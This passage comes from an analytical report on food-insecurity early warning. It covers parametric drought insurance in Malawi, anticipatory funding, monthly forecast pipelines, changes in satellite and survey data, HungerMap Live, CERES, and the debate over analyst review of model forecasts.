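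The corrected estimate was still less than a third of the government's. Reeves points out that the model ignored rising food prices, the damage from the previous year's floods and drought, and the stage of growth at which a dry spell hits. The policy's terms allow a rough calculation of how much money Malawi lost through the low estimate. At the policy's figure of about $42 per person, aid for 2 million people would cost $84 million, about $26 million above the threshold. A payout of $8.1 million is about 31% of that excess. At the same rate, an estimate of 6.5 million people would have entitled Malawi to the full $30 million.

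An interim analysis by African Risk Capacity suggested that the mistake arose because the people who set up the model had focused on matching past droughts. A model can match those droughts very well while assuming a maize variety that farmers have since stopped growing, and a machine-learning model trained on the same years could fail in the same way.

Reeves and the insurer disagree about how the payout came about. Reeves reports that an earlier analysis found that changing the maize type would not be enough to trigger a payout, and that a newspaper reported an agreed sum of $4 million in September. The insurer denied any negotiation. ActionAid opposes this kind of insurance, so its account calls for some caution, but the insurer did confirm that it had no set procedure for reviewing a payout decision. The drought contracts Malawi bought in an earlier four-year scheme never paid out, because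 they used average national rainfall and good rain in one region always offset drought in another.

A trigger agreement should name someone who checks its assumptions with farmers before each season. It also needs a procedure for when field reports contradict the model, with a deadline early enough for the money to be useful.

### Warnings without money

Agencies activated anticipatory plans 146 times in 2025, releasing almost $120 million and reaching 9.6 million people, according to Anticipation Hub's *Anticipatory action reached 9.6 million people in 2025* (2026). Devex's *How humanitarian funding collapsed in 2025* reports that total humanitarian funding fell from $37 billion in 2024 to $20.5 billion in 2025. Anticipatory action therefore received about 0.6% of the 2025 total. Development Initiatives' *Falling short?* puts the 2023 share at 0.7%, counting money available to the plans,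 and cites research finding that about a fifth of humanitarian needs come from highly predictable shocks.

The number of active plans rose from 154 in 2024 to 262 in 2025, but the money released in 2025 was well below the $198 million that Development Initiatives reports for 2023. The total varies with the hazards that occur, and 2023 was an El Niño year, so one comparison doesn't establish a decline. Still, agencies seem to be writing plans faster than donors are funding them.

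Somalia in 2011 is the best-known case of a good warning that led to too little action. Hillbruner and Moloney (2012), whose study Seyffer and colleagues summarise, reconstructed the months before the famine and found that FEWS NET's warnings had been timely and accurate. Decision-makers did not act on them, so a more accurate model would not have changed the outcome.

By July 2016, Malawi's government had an assessment of need and a costed plan, but $304 million of the $395 million was still unfunded. WFP was warning that food had to be in place before the November rains made many roads impassable.

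Money agreed in advance can move quickly. In Bangladesh in 2024, the UN's emergency fund released $6.2 million within 16 minutes of a flood warning, according to the WFP brief, whereas in 2019 aid arrived three months after the flood's peak. Donors still hesitate to make such commitments. In Devex's *Early humanitarian action can save lives, money but it comes with uncertainty*, Shirin Merola, who coordinated WFP's forecast-based financing in Africa, says agencies need money to produce evidence but need evidence to raise money. Merola proposes asking donors to accept the forecasts available now and invest more if they work.

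## Keeping the forecast running when data sources change or stop

Donors can judge a forecast over several seasons only if someone keeps issuing it on time and by a known method. But satellites age, survey budgets shrink and wars break out. Any of these can make a well-tested model go wrong within months, and people may not notice, because software that receives bad data usually still produces a map.

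### One monthly run

Suppose a ministry issues its forecast on the 10th of every month. The run has eight steps.

| Step | Usual failure | Check that catches it |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch the inputs | A download fails and the program reuses last month's file | Compare the newest date inside each file with the date it should have reached |
| Check them | A file has new units, a missing region or zeros where data are missing | Compare totals, ranges and the share of missing values with earlier months |
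| Build features | Two files spell a district's name differently, so it drops out when the program joins them | Count the districts before and after every join |
| Forecast | The program loads an old version of the model | Rerun a past month and require exactly the same answer |
| Compare with last month | A data fault looks like a sudden crisis or recovery | List the districts that changed most and trace each change to an input |
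| Review | An analyst changes a figure without recording why | Store the model's figure beside the analyst's, with a written reason |
| Publish | The website still shows the old map, or shows a missing district as safe | Open the public page, read the date and count the districts in each category |
| Archive | Someone saves the map without its inputs | Rebuild the published forecast from the archive alone |

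Filling missing data with zeros causes some of the worst errors. If the conflict feed stops and the program records zero events, a district at war looks peaceful and the model predicts less food insecurity there. Checking each district for impossible values won't catch this, because most districts do have weeks without violence. The error shows up in the national total, because a country that has recorded 40 to 60 events every week for a year is very unlikely to record none.

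To find out why a forecast changed, the analyst reruns it with last month's data for one input at a time. Suppose a district's probability of Crisis falls from 55% to 30%. Using last month's rainfall gives 31%, last month's prices 32%, and last month's conflict data 54%. The change in the conflict data therefore accounts for nearly the whole fall, and the analyst can call the district to find out whether the fighting has stopped or is just no longer being reported.

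The team also needs a closing time, such as noon on the 8th, after which it stops waiting for late files and uses a fallback. Some systems automate these decisions. *CERES* (Pedersen, 2026) describes a system that estimates the risk of food crises in 43 countries every Monday. The program stops if it fails to fetch or standardise data, but it only logs failures in later steps, including publishing. A ministry whose trigger depends on the map would want an alarm for those later failures, since its users might otherwise keep reading last week's forecast.

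### When a producer replaces an input

Much of the vegetation data used in crop and hunger models comes from MODIS, an instrument on two NASA satellites that launched around 2000 and are at the end of their working lives. VIIRS, an instrument on newer US satellites, is replacing it. Users of the CHIRPS rainfall dataset are also moving from version 2 to version 3. CERES uses MODIS and CHIRPS version 2, so both changes affect it.

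Two instruments looking at the same field give slightly different greenness values. Suppose a district's greenness at flowering averaged 0.52 on the old instrument, with a standard deviation of 0.06, and the new instrument reads 0.04 higher for the same fields on the same dates. In a drought the new instrument reads 0.50. The anomaly is then

$$\frac{0.50-0.52}{0.06}\approx-0.3 \quad\text{against the old average, and}\quad \frac{0.50-0.56}{0.06}=-1.0 \quad\text{against the corrected one.}$$

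A team that simply swaps the files will see a normal season.

The remedy is an overlap period in which both instruments observe the same places. Over $n$ shared dates, the team estimates the difference as

$$\hat\delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\left(x_t^{\text{new}}-x_t^{\text{old}}\right)$$

and adds it to the old values, which puts the whole history on the new scale. The dates must match. If the team compared the old instrument's average for 2003–2017 with the new one's for 2018–2025, a run of wet years would look like a difference between instruments. The difference can also vary with the growth stage and the amount of bare soil, so the team should estimate it separately for each part of the season. If the overlap contains no drought, nobody knows whether the correction holds in one.

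Changes in rainfall data are easier to handle, because the Climate Hazards Center has produced version 3 of its rainfall dataset for past decades as well. A team can refit its model on the full new record, and should never train on version 2 and forecast with version 3.

After refitting, the team repeats the rolling test and runs the old and new models side by side for several months. Suppose that in the same month the old model puts 12 districts above the alert threshold and the new one puts 19. At 1 million dollars per district, the switch would raise the aid bill by 7 million dollars even though conditions in the districts have not changed. The extra districts may need aid, but the agency should check this, and reset the threshold if necessary, before it stops using the old model.

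Producers also correct past data without changing a file's name. To catch this, the team can download the data for the same few past dates every month and compare them with its archived copies.

### When an input disappears

Overlap between old and new data sources does not help when a producer stops publishing. Of the 65 countries and territories selected for the latest global hunger count, 18 were wholly or partly missing, according to FAO and WFP's *Global Report on Food Crises 2026* (2026) and the Joint Research Centre (2026), one of the report's partners. Eight, including Ethiopia and Burkina Faso, were missing entirely. For the other ten, including Türkiye and Rwanda, only displaced people were missing.

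A second widely repeated figure is less well supported. The World Bank's *Global food security monitoring goes dark* (2026) reports that nearly one in three people in crisis-affected areas lived outside official monitoring in 2025. It also reports 44 million such people in the countries without usable data, out of 335 million in the full set of countries, which is about one in eight (13%). The share of countries without data is 28%, so "one in three" may describe countries, not people. The World Bank repeats the claim about people in the key facts of *Global hunger nears one billion as food security monitoring goes dark*.

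Data are also becoming scarcer in countries that still report. WFP's survey interviews fell from 1.1 million in 2024 to 800,000 in 2025, and those of FAO's emergency data programme fell from about 170,000 to 118,000. Some countries cut their Cadre Harmonisé analyses from two a year to one. IPC analyses in Zambia covered about 40% fewer people in 2026 than in 2025. The World Bank cites preliminary reports that only two of 18 countries could collect new data for the March 2026 Cadre Harmonisé round.

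When a hunger classification is missing, the forecast loses both an input and the outcome that would later show whether it was right. The gaps aren't random. FAO and WFP attribute them to difficulty in getting permission to collect or share data, lack of money and low priority, and a government at war is more likely than most to refuse permission.

### Missing values, fallbacks and declining to forecast

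Some models accept missing values directly. In a decision tree, each branching point sends records with a missing value down whichever branch gave the smaller error in training. This works if data go missing for the same reasons as in the training data. But if most places without a classification in the training years were calm ones that nobody saw a need to assess, the model would treat a missing classification as a sign of low risk, even when Ethiopia loses its assessment.

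To measure how losing an input would affect the forecast's accuracy, the team should rerun past forecasts without it and score the results. The deleted data should match what might actually go missing, such as all the data for one country at once. The team can also train simpler versions of the model in advance and agree on when to use them.

| Data available at closing time | What the team issues |
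|---|---|
| Every input is recent enough | The full model's forecast |
| One input is too old | The forecast of a version trained without that input, labelled as such |
| Only a recent hunger classification | That classification carried forward, with its date |
| Too little for any version that has passed its test | No forecast, and a request for an analyst's judgement |

Each input needs a limit on how long its last available value can be reused when new data don't arrive. A team might start with 20 days for rainfall, two months for prices and a year for a hunger classification, then adjust these limits after testing them.

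The team can set an equally explicit rule for when not to publish a forecast. It tests each version with the same inputs missing and compares its Brier score with that of the simplest forecast still available, either the last known classification or the area's average crisis rate. If the version doesn't score better, the team doesn't publish its forecast. As with yield models, the team should also withhold the forecast when key inputs lie far outside the training data.

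Reports must show districts without a forecast differently from safe ones and list the places missing from any total. Otherwise lost coverage can look like an improvement. The global count in ReliefWeb's *Acute Food Insecurity in 2025* fell from 343 million to 318 million people mainly because coverage was lost. Trigger agreements also need a clause for missing data, or no money will be released when the data fail.

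CERES is more permissive. When fewer than three of its six kinds of data are available, it still publishes a probability, but flags the country and widens the stated range. The range shows how much noise in the inputs changes the result. It doesn't cover errors in the model itself, so a flagged probability may be much less certain than it looks.

### War, price shocks and retraining

A forecast can be wrong even when its data arrive on time, because conditions can change after the data are collected. A forecast issued on 10 February 2022 for May would have used rainfall, prices and local conflict from before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February, and those inputs could not have revealed the war. By April, the March food prices would have been outside the range of most training data, and a program that counts out-of-range inputs would have flagged them.

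The same grain price can also mean different things at different times. In many past crises, grain was expensive because the local harvest had failed, so farmers had little to sell. In 2022, war abroad raised prices even where harvests were normal, and a farming family with grain to spare could gain. A model trained on local droughts would overestimate hunger in that family's district and might underestimate it in a city that depends on imported wheat. Range checks don't catch this kind of change, which is called drift.

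Forecast errors reveal drift slowly, because the outcome of a three-month forecast issued in March is the classification for June, which may appear in July or later. Phone surveys and clinic admissions can give earlier signs of drift. For shocks that people can imagine, the team can run scenarios in which a person chooses the assumptions, such as the oil price, and the model estimates the consequences. For example, according to Citizen Portal's *WFP unveils 'Hunger Map Live' to track global acute hunger* (2026), an AI-written summary of a press conference, WFP estimated in April 2026 that about 45 million more people could face acute hunger if oil stayed above $100 until the end of June.

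Refitting a model lets it adjust to changes that have already happened. This requires new outcome data, so the refitting schedule should match how often those data arrive. A model trained on daily surveys can benefit from refitting every month. One trained on FEWS NET outlooks gets new full classifications three times a year, and refitting it in between adds almost nothing.

The length of the training record involves a trade-off. The Food Security Portal's *Predicting Food Crisis* describes a model for 52 countries that trains on the three preceding years and gives recent records more weight. If the weights halved with each year of age, the three years would carry about as much information as

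$$\frac{(1+\frac12+\frac14)^2}{1+\frac14+\frac1{16}}\approx 2.3$$

equally weighted ones. Such a model adapts quickly, but its training data may contain no major drought.

The model's 2025 results are hard to judge. Its estimates of present conditions caught 93% of crises, 61% of its alarms were right, and its accuracy was 55%. For a yes-or-no forecast, the first two figures would mean an accuracy of at least 58%, so the third probably measures something else. The Food Security Portal also doesn't report what share of the records were in Crisis. If it was 60%, forecasting Crisis for every record would have done about as well as the model, catching every crisis with 60% of alarms right.

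Before replacing a working model, the team should score the old and refitted versions on the same recent periods, keep the old one in case they need to return to it, and tell users the date of the change. Refitting right after a shock needs particular care, because a few extreme months can distort the forecasts for ordinary months.

### HungerMap: surveys every day, models in the gaps

The fullest example of a rolling system is HungerMap Live, which WFP launched in January 2020 to monitor more than 90 countries (UN News, 2026). *Modelling and Forecasting Food Insecurity* (Piovani, 2024) describes how interviewers phoned a small quota of households in each area every day, for example five a day or 150 a month, and the map showed the average of the last 30 days. WFP had such surveys in 37 countries by March 2024. Elsewhere, a model estimated food consumption from rainfall, vegetation, prices,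 conflict and other data. Every night the system updated these inputs and the estimates for 53 countries.

The rolling average smooths out noise but is slow to show a deterioration. If a shock raises the share of households with insufficient food consumption from 30% to 60% overnight, the map shows only 40% ten days later and takes 30 days to reach 60%. Even so, phone surveys can be faster than the official process. Piovani shows episodes in Afghanistan, Somalia, Haiti and Guinea in which they revealed a deterioration 67 to 99 days before the IPC published one. These are selected successes, and don't show how often the surveys indicated a deterioration that the IPC never confirmed.

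The model estimates are weaker. Piovani acknowledges that they extrapolate poorly and react slowly to sudden shocks such as conflict and earthquakes. They can also go unchecked for a long time. In WFP's example of Nepal, the last survey in its database dated from October 2021, and every later figure came from the model.

Herteux, Räth and colleagues (2023), in *Forecasting trends in food security with real time data*, added forecasts for the next 60 days in Mali, Nigeria, Syria and Yemen. They used reservoir computing, which is fast to retrain because the network's internal connections are random and fixed, and only the final layer is trained. They trained 100 copies with different random connections and took the median forecast. Before each of 12 test windows from June 2022 to May 2023, they retrained the model with another month of data.

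The typical error was about 5 percentage points, but around 10 where food consumption was getting much worse. The researchers sorted the forecasts into improvement, deterioration and no change, defining a change as more than 4 points over the 60 days. The model's forecasts fell in the right category 48% of the time. Like the alternatives, it missed most deteriorations because it tended to forecast stability. *Forecasting Trends in Food Insecurity with Real-Time Data*, a post about the study, describes the method as "highly effective in predicting sudden drops in food security". That is hard to reconcile with this result, although the method did forecast such drops better than the alternatives.

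Survey noise explains part of the difficulty. With 150 households and a true share of 30%, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.3\times0.7}{150}}\approx 3.7 \text{ points}$$

and the difference between two separate months has a standard error of about 5.3. If the four countries had samples of this size, a region where nothing changed would appear to move by more than 4 points over 40% of the time. No model can forecast that movement.

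The test left out data delays, but the researchers also tried the forecasts live with WFP's offices in Yemen and Haiti. When an input was late, they carried its last value forward, shifted the series or used a forecast of it, and in extreme cases they dropped it. Accuracy didn't seem to suffer, though the sample was small. They suggest this is because the model relies mainly on past values of food consumption. The same reliance may help explain the bias toward "no change", since a model that hardly uses conflict data will respond little to them when a war starts.

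WFP relaunched HungerMap Live in April 2026. According to WFP's announcement, it covers more than 50 countries and provides AI-assisted forecasts of food needs in 16 hunger hotspots, with modelling support from Google. WFP also reports there that its own data collection shrank by 25% in a year. The announcement includes no accuracy figures. WFP's director of food security analysis told reporters that the 30-to-90-day forecasts were internal, according to Citizen Portal. If so, outsiders can't check them. WFP could make this possible by releasing each forecast after its period has passed.

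### CERES and shadow running

Since March 2026, CERES has published the probability that each of its 43 countries will reach Crisis, Emergency or Famine within 90 days. It dates each forecast, gives it a unique code and stores it in a public archive whose version history would show later edits. Pedersen committed in advance to measures and target dates, including Brier scores by June 2026, the share of top-level alerts that came true by September 2026, and a calibration chart by March 2027.

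The forecasts themselves rest on one person's judgement. Pedersen, whose company sells subscriptions to the system, chose the coefficients after reading the literature and examining 87 past IPC records. By the published formula, a country in Phase 3 with a combined stress score of 0.45 and no other warning sign has a logit of

$$-2.10 + 5.80\times0.45 + 2.40\times0.50 = 1.71$$

which is an 85% chance of Crisis. If Pedersen had set the 5.80 a fifth lower, the answer would be 77%. No outcome data yet favour either number.

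Pedersen checked the model on four emergencies, including Somalia in 2011 and South Sudan in 2017, and it gave all four the highest alert. A rule that always gave the highest alert would have done the same. Pedersen rightly calls this a sanity check and doesn't claim that it demonstrates skill. The system also produces its weekly output on time, which shows that the software works but not that the probabilities are useful.

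Shadow running can supply the missing evidence. A team issues dated forecasts on the real schedule, without anyone acting on them, and scores them once the outcomes are known. Unlike a test on past data, this exposes the forecast to late files, broken downloads and events the team did not know about when it built the model. CERES is close to a public shadow run because no funding trigger depends on it, although agencies could still act on its forecasts.

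The details of the CERES plan show how to design such a run.

- **Count independent cases.** With 43 forecasts a week, CERES passes its minimum of 100 for a Brier score within three weeks. Those forecasts describe almost the same 90 days. A year holds about four separate 90-day periods, or 172 country cases, and countries share droughts and price shocks.
- **Use the hardest simple rival.** The planned measure of skill compares CERES with the average crisis rate. In the four historical cases, that average had a Brier score of 0.23 and persistence had 0.05, so beating the average proves little.
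- **Decide what a missing outcome means.** By the published formula, an outcome counts as "no crisis" unless the IPC reported Crisis within 30 days of the forecast's target date. Where the IPC published nothing in that window, a correct warning would count as a false alarm. Leaving such cases out, and reporting how many there were, would be fairer.
- **Freeze the rules.** If the team refits the model during the run, it should score each version separately.

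A shadow run should last at least one full year so that it includes every season. Many districts may still have no onset in that time, which is a reason to start the run before the model is finished.

### Staff and money

Running the forecasts takes little computing power. A CERES run takes at most about 90 seconds on a small cloud server, and Herteux and colleagues expect a personal laptop to be enough for their forecasts, although their search for the best settings used about 70,000 processor hours.

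Interviews cost far more. Surveying 150 households a month in each of a country's 20 regions takes 36,000 interviews a year. At an assumed $10 each, that is $360,000 a year, before any analyst's salary. WFP's 800,000 interviews in 2025 would cover about 22 such countries. The World Bank argues that these systems cost millions and inform decisions involving billions, but their budgets are still fragile. WFP depends entirely on voluntary contributions, mostly from governments.

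The monthly run needs a data engineer, a modeller and a food-security analyst. Half of each person's time is a reasonable starting assumption for one country, with more needed after a shock or while one dataset is replacing another. Each also needs a substitute who has completed a run alone, so that the forecasts continue if someone leaves. Piovani lists constant supervision, training and data checks among WFP's lessons. A grant that pays for building the model and ends at its launch funds none of this work and leaves nobody to refit the model when a new satellite replaces the current one.

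## Fitting the model into the work of analysts

The food-security analyst on the monthly team has to turn the model's output into an assessment the agency will endorse. How much checking this takes depends on how the agency uses the forecast. If the forecast is used to choose which districts to phone, an error wastes an hour, but an error in an official classification can send food to the wrong place.

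### Four uses of a forecast

| Use | What the model must do | Who should answer for an error |
|---|---|---|
| Screening: choosing which areas to examine first | Put most of the areas that will get worse on a list short enough to check | The manager who decides how far down the list staff go |
| Supplying an assumption about rain, prices or yield | Give a calibrated range for that one quantity | The specialist who supplies it and the analyst who accepts it |
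| Challenging a draft classification | Be right often enough when it disagrees with the analysts, using evidence they have not already counted | The analysts, who record why they kept or changed the phase |
| Replacing the classification | Beat the analysts in live use, including on onsets, and issue nothing when the data fail | The organisation that publishes it |

WFP's office in Somalia uses HungerMap Live for screening. According to UN News, the data help staff decide which communities to help first and whether to send cash or specialised treatment for malnutrition, but cannot replace assessments on the ground. The office can reach only one in ten people in need, so the order in which it ranks communities largely determines who gets help.

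False alarms do little harm in screening, but misses are hard to find. If staff check only the top 20 of 100 districts, a crisis in one of the other 80 may never be recorded. A team can estimate its misses by also visiting a few unlisted districts at random. If it visits five a month and finds Crisis in 3 of the year's 60 visits, about 5% of the unlisted districts, or four at any time, are probably in Crisis.

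A forecast has a smaller role when it only supplies an assumption for an analyst's scenario, such as October's maize price. A range is more useful here than a single figure because it shows how bad the scenario could get. FEWS NET writes its assumptions down, so a reviewer can later trace a wrong projection to the price or rainfall assumption behind it. Analysts should also check whether their forecasts share inputs. If the yield, price and pasture forecasts all use the same rainfall file, an error in it can affect all three, and analysts could mistake their agreement for independent evidence.

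To challenge a draft, the analyst has to combine the model's probability with other evidence. Suppose a model gives a district a 30% chance of Crisis, and traders then report empty market stalls. If such reports come from 60% of the districts heading into Crisis and 15% of the others, the odds become

$$\frac{0.30}{0.70}\times\frac{0.60}{0.15} = \frac{12}{7}$$

which is a probability of 63%. This holds only if the report is new information. If the stalls are empty because of fighting that is already in the model's conflict data, the calculation counts the fighting twice. A model that relies heavily on the last known phase is a weak challenger for a similar reason, since it tends to agree with whatever the analysts decided last time.

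### The argument for keeping analysts in charge

*Responsible use of artificial intelligence and machine learning for food security* (Anderson, Becker-Reshef et al., August 2026), a commentary in *Nature Food*, recommends applying these methods selectively, with expert oversight and transparent practices. Two of its 15 authors are FEWS NET staff members, and the pressure to automate threatens work like theirs, but two others, Machefer and Meroni, build forecasting models at the Joint Research Centre.

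According to the University of Maryland, where Anderson works, they would expand machine learning where structured data are plentiful, as in remote sensing, climate and crop forecasting. Where data are sparse, they would use it to help analysts collect and search evidence. Large language models have already saved hours of manual work by digitising agricultural reports, according to WorldPop's *Experts call for “human-in-the-loop” AI to safeguard global food security*. Analysts could also use ordinary-language queries to search decades of FEWS NET reports for past situations that resemble a new one.

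The authors object to letting a model forecast hunger directly without review because, they argue, early warning systems work in places where data are poor, conditions keep changing and armed groups may falsify information. Their main example is East Africa in 2022, when some households faced the most severe form of food insecurity but the representative survey data did not show it. Analysts knew that the Household Hunger Scale, a short set of survey questions, had shortcomings there, so they also used reports of household debt, livestock sales and the condition of animals, and recognised the severity early. Anderson argues that without this expertise, analysts would have detected it much later.

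The case shows that analysts can correct a misleading indicator, but not how often they do so or how often they wrongly dismiss a correct one. The committees that undercounted people near the 20% line were also weighing conflicting indicators.

The commentary recommends that an analyst review every forecast before release and that independent auditors accredit each model as fit to inform decisions about preparedness. Each model should also carry a version number, which helps a ministry tell whether a district's phase changed because of conditions or because of a change to the model. The data should be aggregated or stripped of personal details. *AI and Global Food Security*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, also recommends defining who is responsible for interpreting a forecast, for validating it and for acting on it. Otherwise analysts can blame the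 model for a wrong forecast, while modellers point out that an analyst approved it.

### What FEWS NET does and plans

FEWS NET already uses machine learning much as the commentary recommends. Its data engineers use it to clean and standardise datasets, its scientists use advanced computing to follow the weather, and local teams gather and verify information on the ground. Its analysts still develop the scenarios. In June 2026, Button reported that the network was also starting to use large language models to extract the links that analysts had drawn between causes and outcomes in thousands of its old reports. A typical link might be that a failed rainy season reduces farm work, which in turn lowers wages.

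The next steps are to assemble those links into causal graphs, improve the modelling of prices and markets, and build a structured database of past assumptions. The database would let FEWS NET check how often an assumption like "prices will fall after the harvest" came true in a given area. In the long run, FEWS NET wants a guided system that combines these records with automated reasoning to help field analysts produce forecasts. Button gives no dates or accuracy targets.

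FEWS NET tried to track East African herds by satellite, but the images were taken at noon and missed cattle sheltering under trees. Its staff fear this kind of error. In Ferris, *Gaza and Sudan show why detecting famine cannot just be left to AI*, the FEWS NET engineer Dave English adds that the herds in one region seemed to have died. A hunger model using this count would have treated a living herd as a total loss of income and milk. Someone who knew how herders work could explain the error, but could also have prevented it at the design stage by asking what time the satellite passed. The anecdote is therefore a stronger argument for involving local experts in building models than for having an analyst review every forecast.

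English told Ferris in 2025 that governments and agencies keep asking why FEWS NET doesn't "just use AI for everything". English said FEWS NET had talked to people who had built models of the whole problem, but had not yet seen anything "particularly useful". This assessment came before several of the stronger tests, and no published trial accompanies it.

### The case for more automation

Supporters of automation point out that surveys are slow and expensive, and that conditions may have changed by the time the results arrive. In *Seeing the Signs*, an article for Food Tank, the World Bank economist Carmichael (2025) compares relying on surveys to driving while looking in the rear-view mirror. Carmichael also notes that expert projections can be inconsistent and hard to replicate; a model run again on the same data gives the same answer.

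This consistency makes errors easier to correct. If a formula underestimates crises in herding areas, a modeller can measure the error on past data and correct it everywhere at once. A committee's errors depend on who attended and how the discussion went, so they are harder to measure and correct. Analysts' projections are also only slightly more accurate on average than the last published map.

Models can also cover more places, more often and further ahead. According to PreventionWeb, the news-based model makes monthly forecasts for districts in 37 countries up to 12 months ahead, whereas FEWS NET projects eight months ahead. The Food Security Portal expects its model to cut the cost of assessments. Meanwhile, the human system is losing capacity. According to the World Bank, some countries have disbanded networks of interviewers that took years to build, and the UN's refugee and migration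 agencies have each cut data staff by about 40%. FEWS NET stayed offline until June 2025 and missed its February and June assessments that year. A model that runs on a small server would have cost little to run through the funding freeze.

The argument against requiring an analyst's approval is strongest in places with no assessment at all. The requirement may mean that no warning goes out there, in which case the fair comparison is between an imperfect forecast and no warning.

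### Where the two sides disagree

Both sides say that models should support analysts. Carmichael writes that a model doesn't replace the traditional toolkit, and World Bank data scientists warn that no algorithm can make up for missing evidence about whether conditions are changing. The two sides disagree about whether a model's forecast may be issued, and perhaps release money, before an analyst has approved it. The answer depends on four facts.

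It is unclear whether models predict onsets better than analysts. The news-based model predicted far more outbreaks than FEWS NET in a test on past data, but the Horn of Africa model missed every onset in crop-farming areas. Nobody has published a live comparison of models and analysts on the same dates with the same delays.

**How much do unfamiliar shocks matter?** The commentary's case is strongest for events like the war in Tigray, which no training data resembled. If most onsets follow familiar droughts and price rises, a model could handle most of them and leave analysts free to work on the rest. Counting how many past onsets had a close precedent would help settle the question.

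English says governments can inflate crop yields and misreport inflation. An analyst with contacts in the market may notice. To test whether analysts detect false data, FEWS NET could log each time an analyst rejects a source and later check whether the rejection was right.

The time needed for review depends on how closely analysts check each forecast. Suppose a system issues monthly forecasts for 3,000 districts, or 36,000 a year. At ten minutes each, review takes 6,000 hours, the work of between three and four people. If each forecast needs half a day of phone calls and reading, review takes 144,000 hours, or about 85 people. A ten-minute review would catch a map with the wrong date but not a hidden herd. One compromise is to do the longer review only for districts that are near a funding threshold, have unusual inputs, or have had a sharp change in their forecast. For the others, the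 analyst's approval would mean little more than that the data had passed their checks.

### The monitor in Somalia, Yemen and 15 other countries

The World Bank's Joint Monitoring Reports are the clearest case of a data-driven model built into a government's routine work. The World Bank's *Joint Monitoring Report* describes them as regular snapshots of risk that complement the IPC and that national statistics offices now mostly lead. They mainly produce nowcasts, which estimate present risk and give little lead time.

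The model is simple by design. Penson, Lomme and colleagues, in *A Data-Driven Approach for Early Detection of Food Insecurity*, built it for Yemen and chose simplicity and transparency on purpose. Lomme and Andrée (2025), in *Joint Food Security Monitor*, document the current version. The program converts each indicator, such as fuel prices, exchange rates, rainfall or conflict deaths, to a stable scale, and raises an alert when the indicator crosses a threshold. There are two alert levels, and the difference between them lies in how heavily the modellers penalise each type of error. In simplified form, the thresholds minimise

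$$\text{heightened: } \tfrac23\,\text{FNR}+\tfrac13\,\text{FPR} \qquad \text{critical: } \tfrac13\,\text{FNR}+\tfrac23\,\text{FPR}$$

where FNR is the share of deteriorations missed and FPR the share of calm cases with an alert. Suppose a low threshold misses 20% of deteriorations and raises alerts in 40% of calm cases, while a high one misses 50% and raises alerts in 10%.

| Threshold | Heightened loss | Critical loss |
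|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| High | 0.37 | 0.23 |

The low threshold therefore triggers the heightened alert, and the high threshold triggers the critical alert. But the weights apply to rates, not to numbers of alarms. If 50 of 1,000 cases are deteriorations, the critical alert in this example catches 25 of them and raises 95 false alarms, so only about one in five of its alarms is correct. The weights don't come from any agency's costs and losses, so an agency that wants to tie money to these alerts should set its own threshold.

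A regression then uses the alerts, and in newer versions some of the underlying indicators, to estimate the chance that a district will deteriorate. The program multiplies that chance by the district's population, so a district of 200,000 people with a 30% chance of reaching Emergency adds 60,000 to the national figure.

The Somalia National Bureau of Statistics' *Joint Monitoring Report* (June 2026) estimated that 3.9 million people lived in areas at risk of Emergency or worse. This number is easy to misread as an IPC count of people in those phases. The IPC counts people who are themselves in a phase, and an area can be in Emergency when only 20% of its people are. The bureau warns that IPC estimates for the same places may differ substantially, and notes that its model doesn't formally classify phases.

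Analysts also have to interpret the alerts in the June report. It recorded 132 critical alerts in May, compared with 14 in the report a year earlier. Sixty of the 132 were for fuel prices, which rose across the country because of conflict in the Middle East. Alerts in 60 districts at once indicate a national shock but do little to help analysts decide which district to visit first. The combined drought index produced no alerts, while satellite greenness produced 26 critical ones. The bureau's analysts explain that rain had returned but pasture had not recovered from the previous season, which had failed. The list of the ten districts most at risk includes Buur Hakaba, where the IPC separately found a risk of famine and 37.1% of children acutely malnourished. The model correctly listed the district, but the alerts could not show that it was close to famine.

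Changes in the estimates over time need the same care. Somalia National Bureau of Statistics' *Somalia Joint Monitoring Report Issue 4* (2025) estimated that 1.73 million people were in areas at risk of Emergency. The figure then more than doubled in six months, which the bureau attributes mainly to food prices. But Lomme and Andrée warn that different versions of the World Bank's data are not directly comparable, because the modellers reselect the indicators and thresholds as new data arrive. If the Somali reports follow the same practice, part of the increase may come from changes to the model. Running the June version of the model on November's data would show how much.

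On 5 February 2026, Somalia activated its national preparedness plan for food crises for the first time. According to the World Bank's *Joint Communiqué* (2026), the statistics bureau monitored the risk, the planning ministry coordinated consultations and the prime minister gave final approval. The World Bank says the monitoring supported the activation, which mobilised $50 million from its crisis fund once officials had approved it. The IPC also published an analysis that month, which put 6.5 million people in Phase 3 or worse, so nobody can tell how much the model added.

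In September 2025, Carmichael reported that the model was running in Somalia and Yemen and captured past crisis conditions with about 80% accuracy, but gave no persistence baseline. The goal was to reach 15 countries by 2026, and by one measure the World Bank has passed it. Lomme and Andrée (2026), in *Joint Food Security Monitor*, describe an October 2026 release with monthly data up to September for 17 countries and 3,024 areas. The countries include Ethiopia and Burkina Faso, both missing from the latest global count.

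However, a country has adopted the model only when its staff issue reports and its officials consult them, which is harder to achieve than launching a dataset. Somalia had published its fifth report by June 2026. Yemen's eleventh was the *Yemen Joint Monitoring Report* (2025) from ACAPS, a non-profit that analyses humanitarian crises. The World Bank still names these two countries as its examples of the joint process. It has published open data for the other 15, but this does not show that their governments use it. The coverage argument also needs qualifying, since FEWS NET still assesses Ethiopia. The model learns its thresholds from past classifications, and where assessments have truly stopped, nobody can recalibrate or check it.

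### What a feature-importance chart can tell an analyst

Many forecasting tools come with a bar chart of the inputs that pushed a forecast up or down. A common method, SHAP, divides the difference between a forecast and the model's average forecast among the inputs. Suppose the model's average forecast is a 30% chance of Crisis. Rainfall alone would move a district's forecast to 40%, price alone to 50%, and both together to 70%. Rainfall adds 10 points if it is counted first and 20 if it is counted after price, so its share is the average, 15. Price adds 20 or 30 points, so its share is 25. The two shares add up to the full 40-point rise.

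The chart lets an analyst check a forecast for faulty inputs. If low conflict is pulling down the forecast for a district where the analyst knows there is fighting, the conflict feed has probably failed. The chart doesn't show what caused the hunger or what would relieve it. For Ukraine, Machefer and colleagues found that rainfall, vegetation and similar inputs had the most influence on the model's forecasts. They link this to wartime damage to farmland, which an analyst who read the chart as a list of causes would mistake for the effects of bad weather.

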